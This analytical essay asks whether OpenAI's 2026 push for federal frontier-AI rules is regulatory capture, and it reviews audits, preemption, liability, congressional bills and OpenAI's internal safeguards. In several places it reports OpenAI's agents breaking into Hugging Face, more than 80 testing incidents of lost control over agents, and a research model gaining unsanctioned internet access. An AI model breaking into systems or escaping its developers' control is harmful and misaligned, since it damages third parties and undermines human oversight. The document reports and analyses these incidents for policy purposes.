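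*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower and more useful definition, in which capture occurs when an industry co-opts regulation "to prioritize private over public welfare", so the public has to lose something. The 17 experts interviewed for the paper worried mainly that capture of American AI policy would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. An industry can therefore capture policy by keeping rules out as well as by writing them.

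Most of the experts also named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence. OpenAI did this in June by giving Congress a complete framework to start from.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI policy is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask those same firms for help. The Blueprint would reduce this dependence in some ways by letting CAISI offer competitive pay and fund independent assessors. But it also proposes temporary "tours of duty" in government for experienced AI researchers and engineers, who may be reluctant to criticize a lab they expect to return to.

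A company's self-interest in a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order already pays to screen its customers. A law like California's AB 1864 would help the company, because competitors could no longer undercut it by skipping the checks. The public would gain too. A critic who calls such a law harmful would have to show that screening does little good, costs too much, or takes the place of something better. A company's motives are still a good reason to read its proposal closely, especially for what it leaves out.

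A company's arguments can also be a warning sign of regulatory capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. OpenAI used versions of all three against state laws in 2024 and 2025. It still appeals to American leadership, but now to argue for binding rules. By this measure, and by the experts' worry about weak regulation, its March 2025 voluntary plan looks more like capture than its 2026 request does.

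### Would the rules burden smaller competitors?

The Next Web argued that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already did everything on Lehane's list, so writing the list into law would create "a compliance floor that a large company steps over", while a smaller company would need a new department to comply. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, also reports that critics see OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for safety rules as partly an attempt to entrench the companies' positions.

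OpenAI did already follow many of the procedures. In May, OpenAI wrote that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required.

But following a procedure is easier than proving to a regulator that it works. OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, so the company would have struggled to meet a legal duty to demonstrate effective safeguards. It may also have disclosed too little. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of those incidents might not have required notice to victims under Lehane's proposal, but the gap is large enough to doubt that OpenAI already did everything it wanted the law to require.

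OpenAI responds to the worry about small companies by saying that the rules would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Lehane says a federal framework should not weaken competition or entrench incumbents. The Blueprint similarly says that regulation should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Limiting the rules to those laboratories addresses the worry well for a start-up with a small model, but not fully for a company that is catching up with them.

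The table shows the difference for three invented companies, using SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It assumes that meeting all the law's duties costs any company $10 million a year, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Leading laboratory | Fast-growing challenger | Small open-model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
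| Revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | $300 million | $10 million |
| Revenue in 2027 | $40 billion | $600 million | $20 million |
| Duties in 2027 | All | Mainly basic transparency reports and incident reports | None |
| Duties in 2028 | All | All | None |
| Full cost as a share of 2027 revenue | 0.025% | 1.7% | 50%, if the law applied |

Complying with SB 53 would put the small developer in serious trouble, but it doesn't have to comply, so the law avoids the outcome that critics most often warn about. The challenger also gets some relief, because the full duties apply to it only from the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

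Once it does, it pays nearly 70 times as large a share of its revenue as the leading laboratory, for which the expense is negligible. That is a real disadvantage but probably not a decisive one, because a company that can afford a training run of this size, which likely costs tens of millions of dollars or more, can usually afford a compliance team.

The federal proposal could be harder on the challenger. The Blueprint reserves yearly audits for "large" developers, but a model's capabilities would determine whether it needs CAISI evaluations and periodic technical assessments. If Congress used capability alone, regardless of company size, The Next Web's argument would hold, because the challenger would face these requirements as soon as its model was capable enough, even with only $300 million in revenue.

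Waiting might hurt the challenger more than the paperwork would. If CAISI took two months to evaluate a model, the leading laboratory could keep selling its existing products, while the challenger might need that one release to raise money. OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI is bad for safety, but it would protect smaller companies from an indefinite wait.

Exempting a smaller challenger altogether would be hard to justify, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue. Congress could instead reduce the burden on smaller firms by paying for evaluations and making technical assessments cheaper.

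OpenAI might gain more from other parts of its plan. Under the Blueprint, federal agencies would refuse to buy products for sensitive uses if they relied on frontier models that nobody had properly evaluated. A start-up selling software to the government would then have a reason to build on OpenAI's tested model rather than a newcomer's untested one. Tighter export controls on chips would also hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors, including developers of open models.

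Established companies may also have an information advantage. The Next Web reported that the government's existing rules for reviewing frontier models were secret, and that the companies that had read them were the established ones. Publishing as much of the testing process as security allowed would be an easy way to help newcomers.

Large laboratories also want more freedom to work together. The Blueprint asks for legal certainty so that they can share information about threats, incidents and testing methods. Mills describes a July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information. Sharing a warning about an attack does little harm to competition. An agreement among the leading laboratories on when to slow development is riskier, because it could shield them from competition as well as protect the public. An exemption for threat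 information would not obviously cover such an agreement.

Some evidence suggests that technology companies don't seek regulation mainly to block competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of trying to create new barriers. OpenAI could be an exception to this general pattern, but the details of its proposal look more like an attempt to get rules that every leading laboratory could accept than an attempt to destroy start-ups. OpenAI seems to have given little thought to a company that reaches the frontier before it becomes rich.

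### Would federal rules reduce OpenAI's legal exposure?

OpenAI was already facing lawsuits when Lehane made his request. Florida had sued the company and Altman in June, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). More suits followed the Hugging Face break-in. By September 4, California had announced an investigation of the break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company a year after it restructured.

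Other legal actions came after the September request and so cannot have caused it, although OpenAI had reason to expect trouble from California. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

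The requested rules would do little for OpenAI in the Florida case, which concerns the marketing of a consumer product. They are much closer to the subject of California's complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is suing under California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

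The fines might be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reported, and he is suing both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The greater threat is probably a court order that changes how the company develops its models.

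Lehane's post does not discuss liability, and the Blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" but does not rule out narrower protections. Congress might, for example, let a developer cite compliance with federal standards as evidence of reasonable care. Khan notes that OpenAI covers liability in a single principle but specifies other elements, especially preemption, in much more detail.

Preemption might help OpenAI more than any explicit limit on liability. General laws like those Bonta is using would probably survive, but OpenAI could argue that a court order on how it monitors its models regulates frontier safety just as a statute would. American courts have accepted similar arguments about some medical devices that federal regulators had approved. The argument would be weaker for AI models, because CAISI would not approve them and a developer that wants the final say over releases would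 find it harder to claim that the government made the decision.

A new federal law would also normally apply only to conduct after it took effect, so OpenAI could not count on it to remove liability for the July break-in.

Other parts of the request would make lawsuits easier. Victims of break-ins would learn whom to sue, and both the yearly audits and CAISI's published findings could supply evidence against the company. A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for this. The desire for legal protection explains OpenAI's March 2025 plan and its support for the Illinois liability bill much better than it explains the September request.

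OpenAI could still benefit from a clear standard. Bonta's complaint shows that voluntary commitments carry legal risk, because a company that makes misleading claims about its safeguards may violate consumer protection law even if it was not required to have them. If federal rules were in place, OpenAI could cite its compliance in its defense, though that would not excuse a false statement.

Industry-wide rules would also make the problem look less specific to OpenAI. When Bonta sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that Bonta appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to help advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

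### The stock market listing

In June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. In her report on Lehane's request, Shah mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, but she did not say that this explained the request.

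A company about to sell shares would want predictable regulation and more customers. Investors generally prefer risks they can estimate, and one federal law would be easier to plan for than a series of state laws. The Blueprint twice promises "regulatory certainty". Lehane also wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people didn't trust the technology enough to adopt it, and he called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption".

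The dates fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI published the Blueprint in the same month that it announced its filing, and such filings usually take months to prepare. The listing could therefore have influenced OpenAI's acceptance of audits in May and mandatory testing in June, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The July break-in happened too late to have influenced either decision.

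The listing does less to explain why OpenAI spoke so forcefully in September. Two days after Lehane's post, Altman ruled out going public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. OpenAI no longer had to reassure buyers of its shares that autumn, but it still had a reason to want settled rules before 2027. Altman said the company first had to work out what safety would require and how industry and governments could cooperate.

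Safety may not have been the only reason for the IPO delay. In June, Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company was considering a 2027 listing because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Garfinkle thought the safety fears were valid, but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

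Strict regulation could also make the shares less valuable. A rule that forced OpenAI to stop developing a model might cost it billions of dollars in sales, and each notice of a new break-in could frighten investors. The best outcome for a listing would be mandatory rules that make the company look trustworthy but can't stop a release, and OpenAI's proposal is close to that. The company therefore had little financial incentive to drop its opposition to a CAISI veto. This doesn't prove that investors were the reason for that opposition, since Altman had objected to government approval a year before the filing.

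Frontier safety rules also would not remove all the obstacles to a listing. Lehane's request does not address Altman's business dealings, which ten state attorneys general have asked the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to scrutinize, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Was it just publicity?

A company risks little by calling for a law that nobody expects to pass soon. It gets favorable headlines immediately and may never have to take on the duties. The Next Web made a related point when Lehane said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, calling his statement "a commitment to nobody". Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies.

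On September 9, OpenAI also appointed a prominent AI safety researcher to its nonprofit foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing as closer to public relations than to proactive governance. OpenAI's agreement with California required it to add a director who did not also serve on the for-profit company's board, and the deadline was about six weeks away. The appointment may still have been a good one.

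A desire for good publicity best explains the vague parts of Lehane's request, because he could show that OpenAI favored regulation without saying which bill or penalties it would accept. It poorly explains the proposed duty to notify victims of break-ins. Few voters would notice such a technical rule, and proposing it reminded journalists of incidents that OpenAI would have liked them to forget.

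OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois was also more than publicity, because the company will have to hire the auditors and publish their findings. OpenAI would show an even more serious commitment by backing a specific federal bill that includes penalties while it had a chance to weaken that bill.

Even a vague request for rules carries some risk for OpenAI. If the company later opposes a bill that contains the rules it asked for, lawmakers can quote Lehane's post. This gives OpenAI a reason to be consistent, although complying with the law might well harm it more than the embarrassment would.

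### Too weak or too strict?

Many of the proposal's critics want stronger rules. Khan doubts it would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI's reforms since the break-in are still voluntary and that the company has not shown enough implementation or transparency. Zvi was more favorable to the Blueprint in June. He thought exchanging federal safety rules for preemption could be "the Minimum Viable Deal", but only if the details were good.

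The risk of capture is also greatest in the details. Congress could pass a moderate law that leaves CAISI unable to block a release and stops states from requiring more. The leading laboratories would then have stable rules, and the public could no longer get stricter ones from the states. This matters more than the cost to start-ups, which Congress could fix with a sensible exemption. Letting states exceed the federal requirements would reduce the risk considerably.

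Critics on the other side object to strict federal regulation itself. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge of "regulatory capture" against a plan that Anthropic's Amodei published in November. Sacks was not describing OpenAI's September request, which was less strict. Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

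Someone who shares Sacks's suspicion could make a similar case against OpenAI's mandatory tests. But the waiting period in Amodei's plan would affect the most advanced companies first, including Anthropic, and could give their competitors time to catch up. A government power to block training is more worrying for competition, because officials might use it against a newcomer with few political allies. OpenAI's request avoids that danger because it would not give CAISI this power, but it would also provide weaker protection against a reckless developer.

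*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises a different objection to central regulation. AI companies could gain too much influence over a regulator, even without corruption, but so could groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies. These groups might use safety rules to protect their jobs. OpenAI's plan gives them little opportunity to do so because it covers a short list of extreme risks, not the ordinary use of AI in classrooms or law firms. They would have more opportunity if Congress gave CAISI a much wider remit, and the Blueprint calls for the office to be able to take on new responsibilities as AI advances.

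## What has OpenAI done about it since September 2026?

Lehane's September 9 post named no federal bill, but six days later he backed part of one. By early December OpenAI had also signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump and called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. All three leading proposals in Congress would let the government block a model, but it was still unclear whether OpenAI would accept such a law.

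### The FRONTIER Act

The bill Lehane partly backed was the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced it in the House on July 23, as announced in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, apparently the one Lehane had praised earlier that month. That draft drew substantial criticism because it would have overridden state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

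The July bill would have required the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. Its rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but states would generally have kept authority over how people deploy and use AI.

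FAI's reference to "new state laws" suggests that existing ones would have survived. If so, Illinois could have kept its yearly audits, but Massachusetts could not have added its own once the federal rules took effect. This was close to the deal OpenAI had proposed in June, though more favorable to states that had already passed laws.

Lehane announced OpenAI's support for the audit requirement on September 15, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, but OpenAI had already asked for one in its June Blueprint. Its support for a provision in a bill was new, and lawmakers could now hold it to that position.

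This endorsement is the most concrete step OpenAI has taken in Congress since its request. It also partly answers the complaint that Lehane could call for regulation without choosing a bill. But he endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act. The audits were the easiest part for OpenAI to accept, because it had already supported them in Illinois, while the power to suspend a model would have been harder to accept.

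Trahan later revised the bill. The new version does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It also lost its Republican co-leader, at least for now. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new bill.

OpenAI supported the earlier version of the bill but may not support the revision. The company wanted federal rules partly to stop states from going further, and the revised bill would let states do so. OpenAI's response would be a good test of how much it cares about preemption compared with safety rules.

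### Talks in the Senate

OpenAI was also following bipartisan negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. On September 14, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the company was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might produce a law that let the industry police itself.

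In the same week, OpenAI backed mandatory audits in the House and was the keenest supporter of Senate talks that critics considered too soft. A company might reasonably do both if it mainly wanted Congress to pass something, and Lehane had written that OpenAI would not "let the perfect become the enemy of the good". But a company content with a weak law could take the same position, and OpenAI's support for the talks doesn't show whether it was trying to make the result stricter.

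In a September 16 letter to the Senate, a coalition of safety and consumer groups acknowledged that AI companies had made progress on voluntary agreements but argued that these would fall short without binding federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Encode AI and the Institute for Family Studies.

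The groups and OpenAI agreed that outside audits should be mandatory. They disagreed on two larger matters:

- **Who sets the standard.** The groups wanted the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards. OpenAI's Blueprint leaves the release decision to the developer.
- **What states can do.** The groups wanted federal law to be a floor that states could exceed. OpenAI wanted it to replace state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive framework was in place.

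OpenAI was not the main reason Congress had passed nothing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Speaker Mike Johnson, who has a large say over what the House votes on, told CNN that he favored a "partnership" with AI companies.

### Three proposals in December

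By December 4, Congress had two more proposals to consider. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues, except for OpenAI's positions.

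| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards, which also apply before internal use |
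| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status on December 4 | Revised bill without a Republican co-leader | Introduced | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| OpenAI's position | Backed audits in the July version; unclear on the revision | Unclear | Unclear |

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft were only days old, and OpenAI's positions on them were still unclear, but its earlier statements give some idea of what it would like and dislike in them.

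The MONITOR Act's licensing system is what Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 and called "disastrous" in 2025. It also conflicts with the Blueprint, which would not give CAISI a veto. But OpenAI may have less to lose from licensing than it did in 2025. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. If a company already waits for officials' informal approval, a law could at least specify what officials are looking for and how long they may take.

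In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He thought one of the most promising suggestions was to put truly independent monitors inside the companies, and he wanted a law requiring all of them to do this. OpenAI's request may therefore have helped produce a stricter bill than it asked for, though several other companies had also been calling for rules.

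The SAFE draft goes further than OpenAI on liability. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the earlier break-in example, OpenAI's September rules would require the developer to notify the billing software company. The SAFE draft would probably also make the developer pay for the $4 million in repairs.

The draft includes a measure for slowing development that OpenAI has said it wants. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

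In September, Lehane called for shared standards on slowing or stopping, but with no agency to enforce them. The SAFE draft would let CAISI enforce such limits, so OpenAI could easily show that it meant what it said by endorsing that clause, even if it objected to the rest of the draft.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028.

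It probably won't pass that soon. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will also take control then. Lehane had asked Congress to act before it adjourned, but the more important decisions about OpenAI's request now seem likely to come in 2027.

### The agreement with Trump

In October, OpenAI made another voluntary commitment. Brockman and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement that President Trump had proposed, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a summary of a Reuters report by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI tools did not break into or access technical systems in unintended ways.

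Both promises match parts of OpenAI's September request. But the agreement is voluntary, and the promise about break-ins is very difficult to keep. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face in July, and the promise does not cover how the company will prevent another attack or what it will owe the victim if it fails.

The promise on auditors is easier to check. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later. It will be easy to see which companies have hired an auditor by the deadline, but judging the auditor's quality is much harder. The Illinois law's rules on auditors' independence partly address this problem.

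A company that ignored the deadline would presumably face political pressure rather than a fine. That pressure might be strong, since OpenAI and its rivals depend on good relations with the White House. But it could disappear if Trump lost interest or a new president took office, which is the usual argument for putting such duties in law.

Signing the agreement is consistent with the September request, which included voluntary measures alongside federal law. The agreement would be a bad sign only if OpenAI began citing it as a reason for Congress to do less.

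Brockman's donations to Leading the Future made some critics doubt OpenAI's commitment. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance said some industry leaders might be backing safety rules in public because the rules are popular with voters, while funding candidates who oppose them. That is a fair criticism of Brockman, but his donations are weak evidence about OpenAI's own lobbying.

### From "pacing" to "speed limits"

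OpenAI's language about slowing AI development became stronger that autumn. Axios reported that Altman was among the executives who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman responded by supporting safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman warned against losing control of powerful systems, but also against letting a few organizations hold too much power over AI.

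Altman supported managing the pace of AI but added that this did not mean stopping innovation. OpenAI had already requested the measures he named. Gold and Wu pointed out that the chief executives' sudden agreement made Congress seem closer to acting than it was, since lawmakers had reached no consensus.

Later that month, Altman took a more optimistic message to the UN Security Council, calling for an approach to AI that would lead to a "new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). This is a hope about what AI could do for people, and it doesn't commit OpenAI or any government to a rule.

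On November 1, two days before the midterm elections, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI would soon propose "speed limits" for AI, meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, intended to keep people in control. He said OpenAI would lobby Congress for them more aggressively, starting in the lame-duck session after the election.

Speed limits were part of a broader campaign to prepare for a less friendly Washington. OpenAI also planned to promote international standards, ideas for helping workers, and state legislation giving communities more say over data centers, which it wanted to rename "AI compute campuses". Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, some of which were repackaged old ideas.

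This is better evidence of an electoral motive than anything from the spring, because OpenAI openly timed its announcements around the midterms and hoped to influence the 2028 presidential candidates. But Lehane said the company's urgency on frontier safety was a response to rapidly advancing capabilities. Both could be true, since a company worried about its models would still choose a good moment to lobby.

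On November 30, Altman and Brockman published the fullest explanation so far, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that OpenAI should keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

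*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI labs to set the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. This is closer to the voluntary industry standards Lehane offered in September than to the mandatory safeguards he had promised four weeks earlier. Such an agreement could be a first step toward a law, but a lab that refused to join or later left could keep developing AI beyond the limits.

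Altman's proposal would restrict how capable models can be until safeguards catch up, not how fast they improve, so it is also not quite a speed limit. A lab that completed its safeguards quickly could raise its models' capabilities just as quickly, but if the safeguards turned out to be very difficult, the limit could stop progress for years. In that case, the delay would cost OpenAI money and a voluntary agreement would be most likely to break down.

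The labs would also need a way to compare AI with people. A model might be better than any mathematician at proving theorems but worse than an ordinary office worker at noticing that an instruction makes no sense. The labs might have to stop now if the limit were based on the model's best skill, but not for a long time if it were based on its worst. So the choice of measure could matter more than the limit itself, and the labs should not be the only ones choosing that measure.

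Anthropic made more specific commitments on the same day. In an essay that also called for a "speed limit", Amodei said the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Landymore reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Anthropic's commitments are also voluntary, and 14 days is not long, but anyone can understand them. OpenAI's limits still need a number and a way to measure it. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as though he had no control over it. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had paused some of its own work, but it could still set a limit for itself while it waited for its competitors to agree.

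### The four California bills

OpenAI had more success in California, where all four bills that Lehane endorsed became law. Governor Newsom signed them on three different days, which helps explain why reports give different dates.

| Bill | Subject | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Organizations that assess AI risks | September 9 |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Children's use of companion chatbots | September 10 |
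| AB 1864 | Companies that make genetic material | September 30 |

Newsom signed the two auditing bills on the same day that OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement probably didn't affect his decision. But OpenAI took a side in an industry dispute by endorsing them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate California system for AI audits while national and international standards were still developing.

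OpenAI made almost the same argument against state regulation in 2025, warning of a patchwork of state laws. It has not explained why the argument no longer applies to audits. Perhaps it no longer expected Congress to act soon, or thought California's system would become the model for a federal one, as Lehane's post suggests.

The chatbot law is more awkward for OpenAI to support. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and companies like OpenAI could face legal liability if they fail to act when a child is at risk. OpenAI said the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The company had signaled its support before September 9, so this endorsement had a better chance of influencing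 the governor, although the bill was already widely supported.

AB 1864 took Newsom the longest to sign. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the bills he signed on September 30, three weeks after OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's support could have helped, but there is no evidence that Newsom was considering a veto.

### Changes inside OpenAI

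OpenAI has also adopted some of the practices it wants the law to require. It soon had to act on Lehane's promise to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

This pause went further than any rule OpenAI requested in September would have required, since none of them could force a halt. That OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for 11 days is good evidence that it took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that it would stop for several months, or while a competitor was about to overtake it.

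OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This resembles the Blueprint's requirement that developers explain why the remaining risk is under control. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The first review covers internal use, which CAISI's evaluation before public release would come too late to address.

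OpenAI currently judges its own safety cases. Under the rules it has requested, it would still have the final say even if outside assessors objected. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would give that decision to the government.
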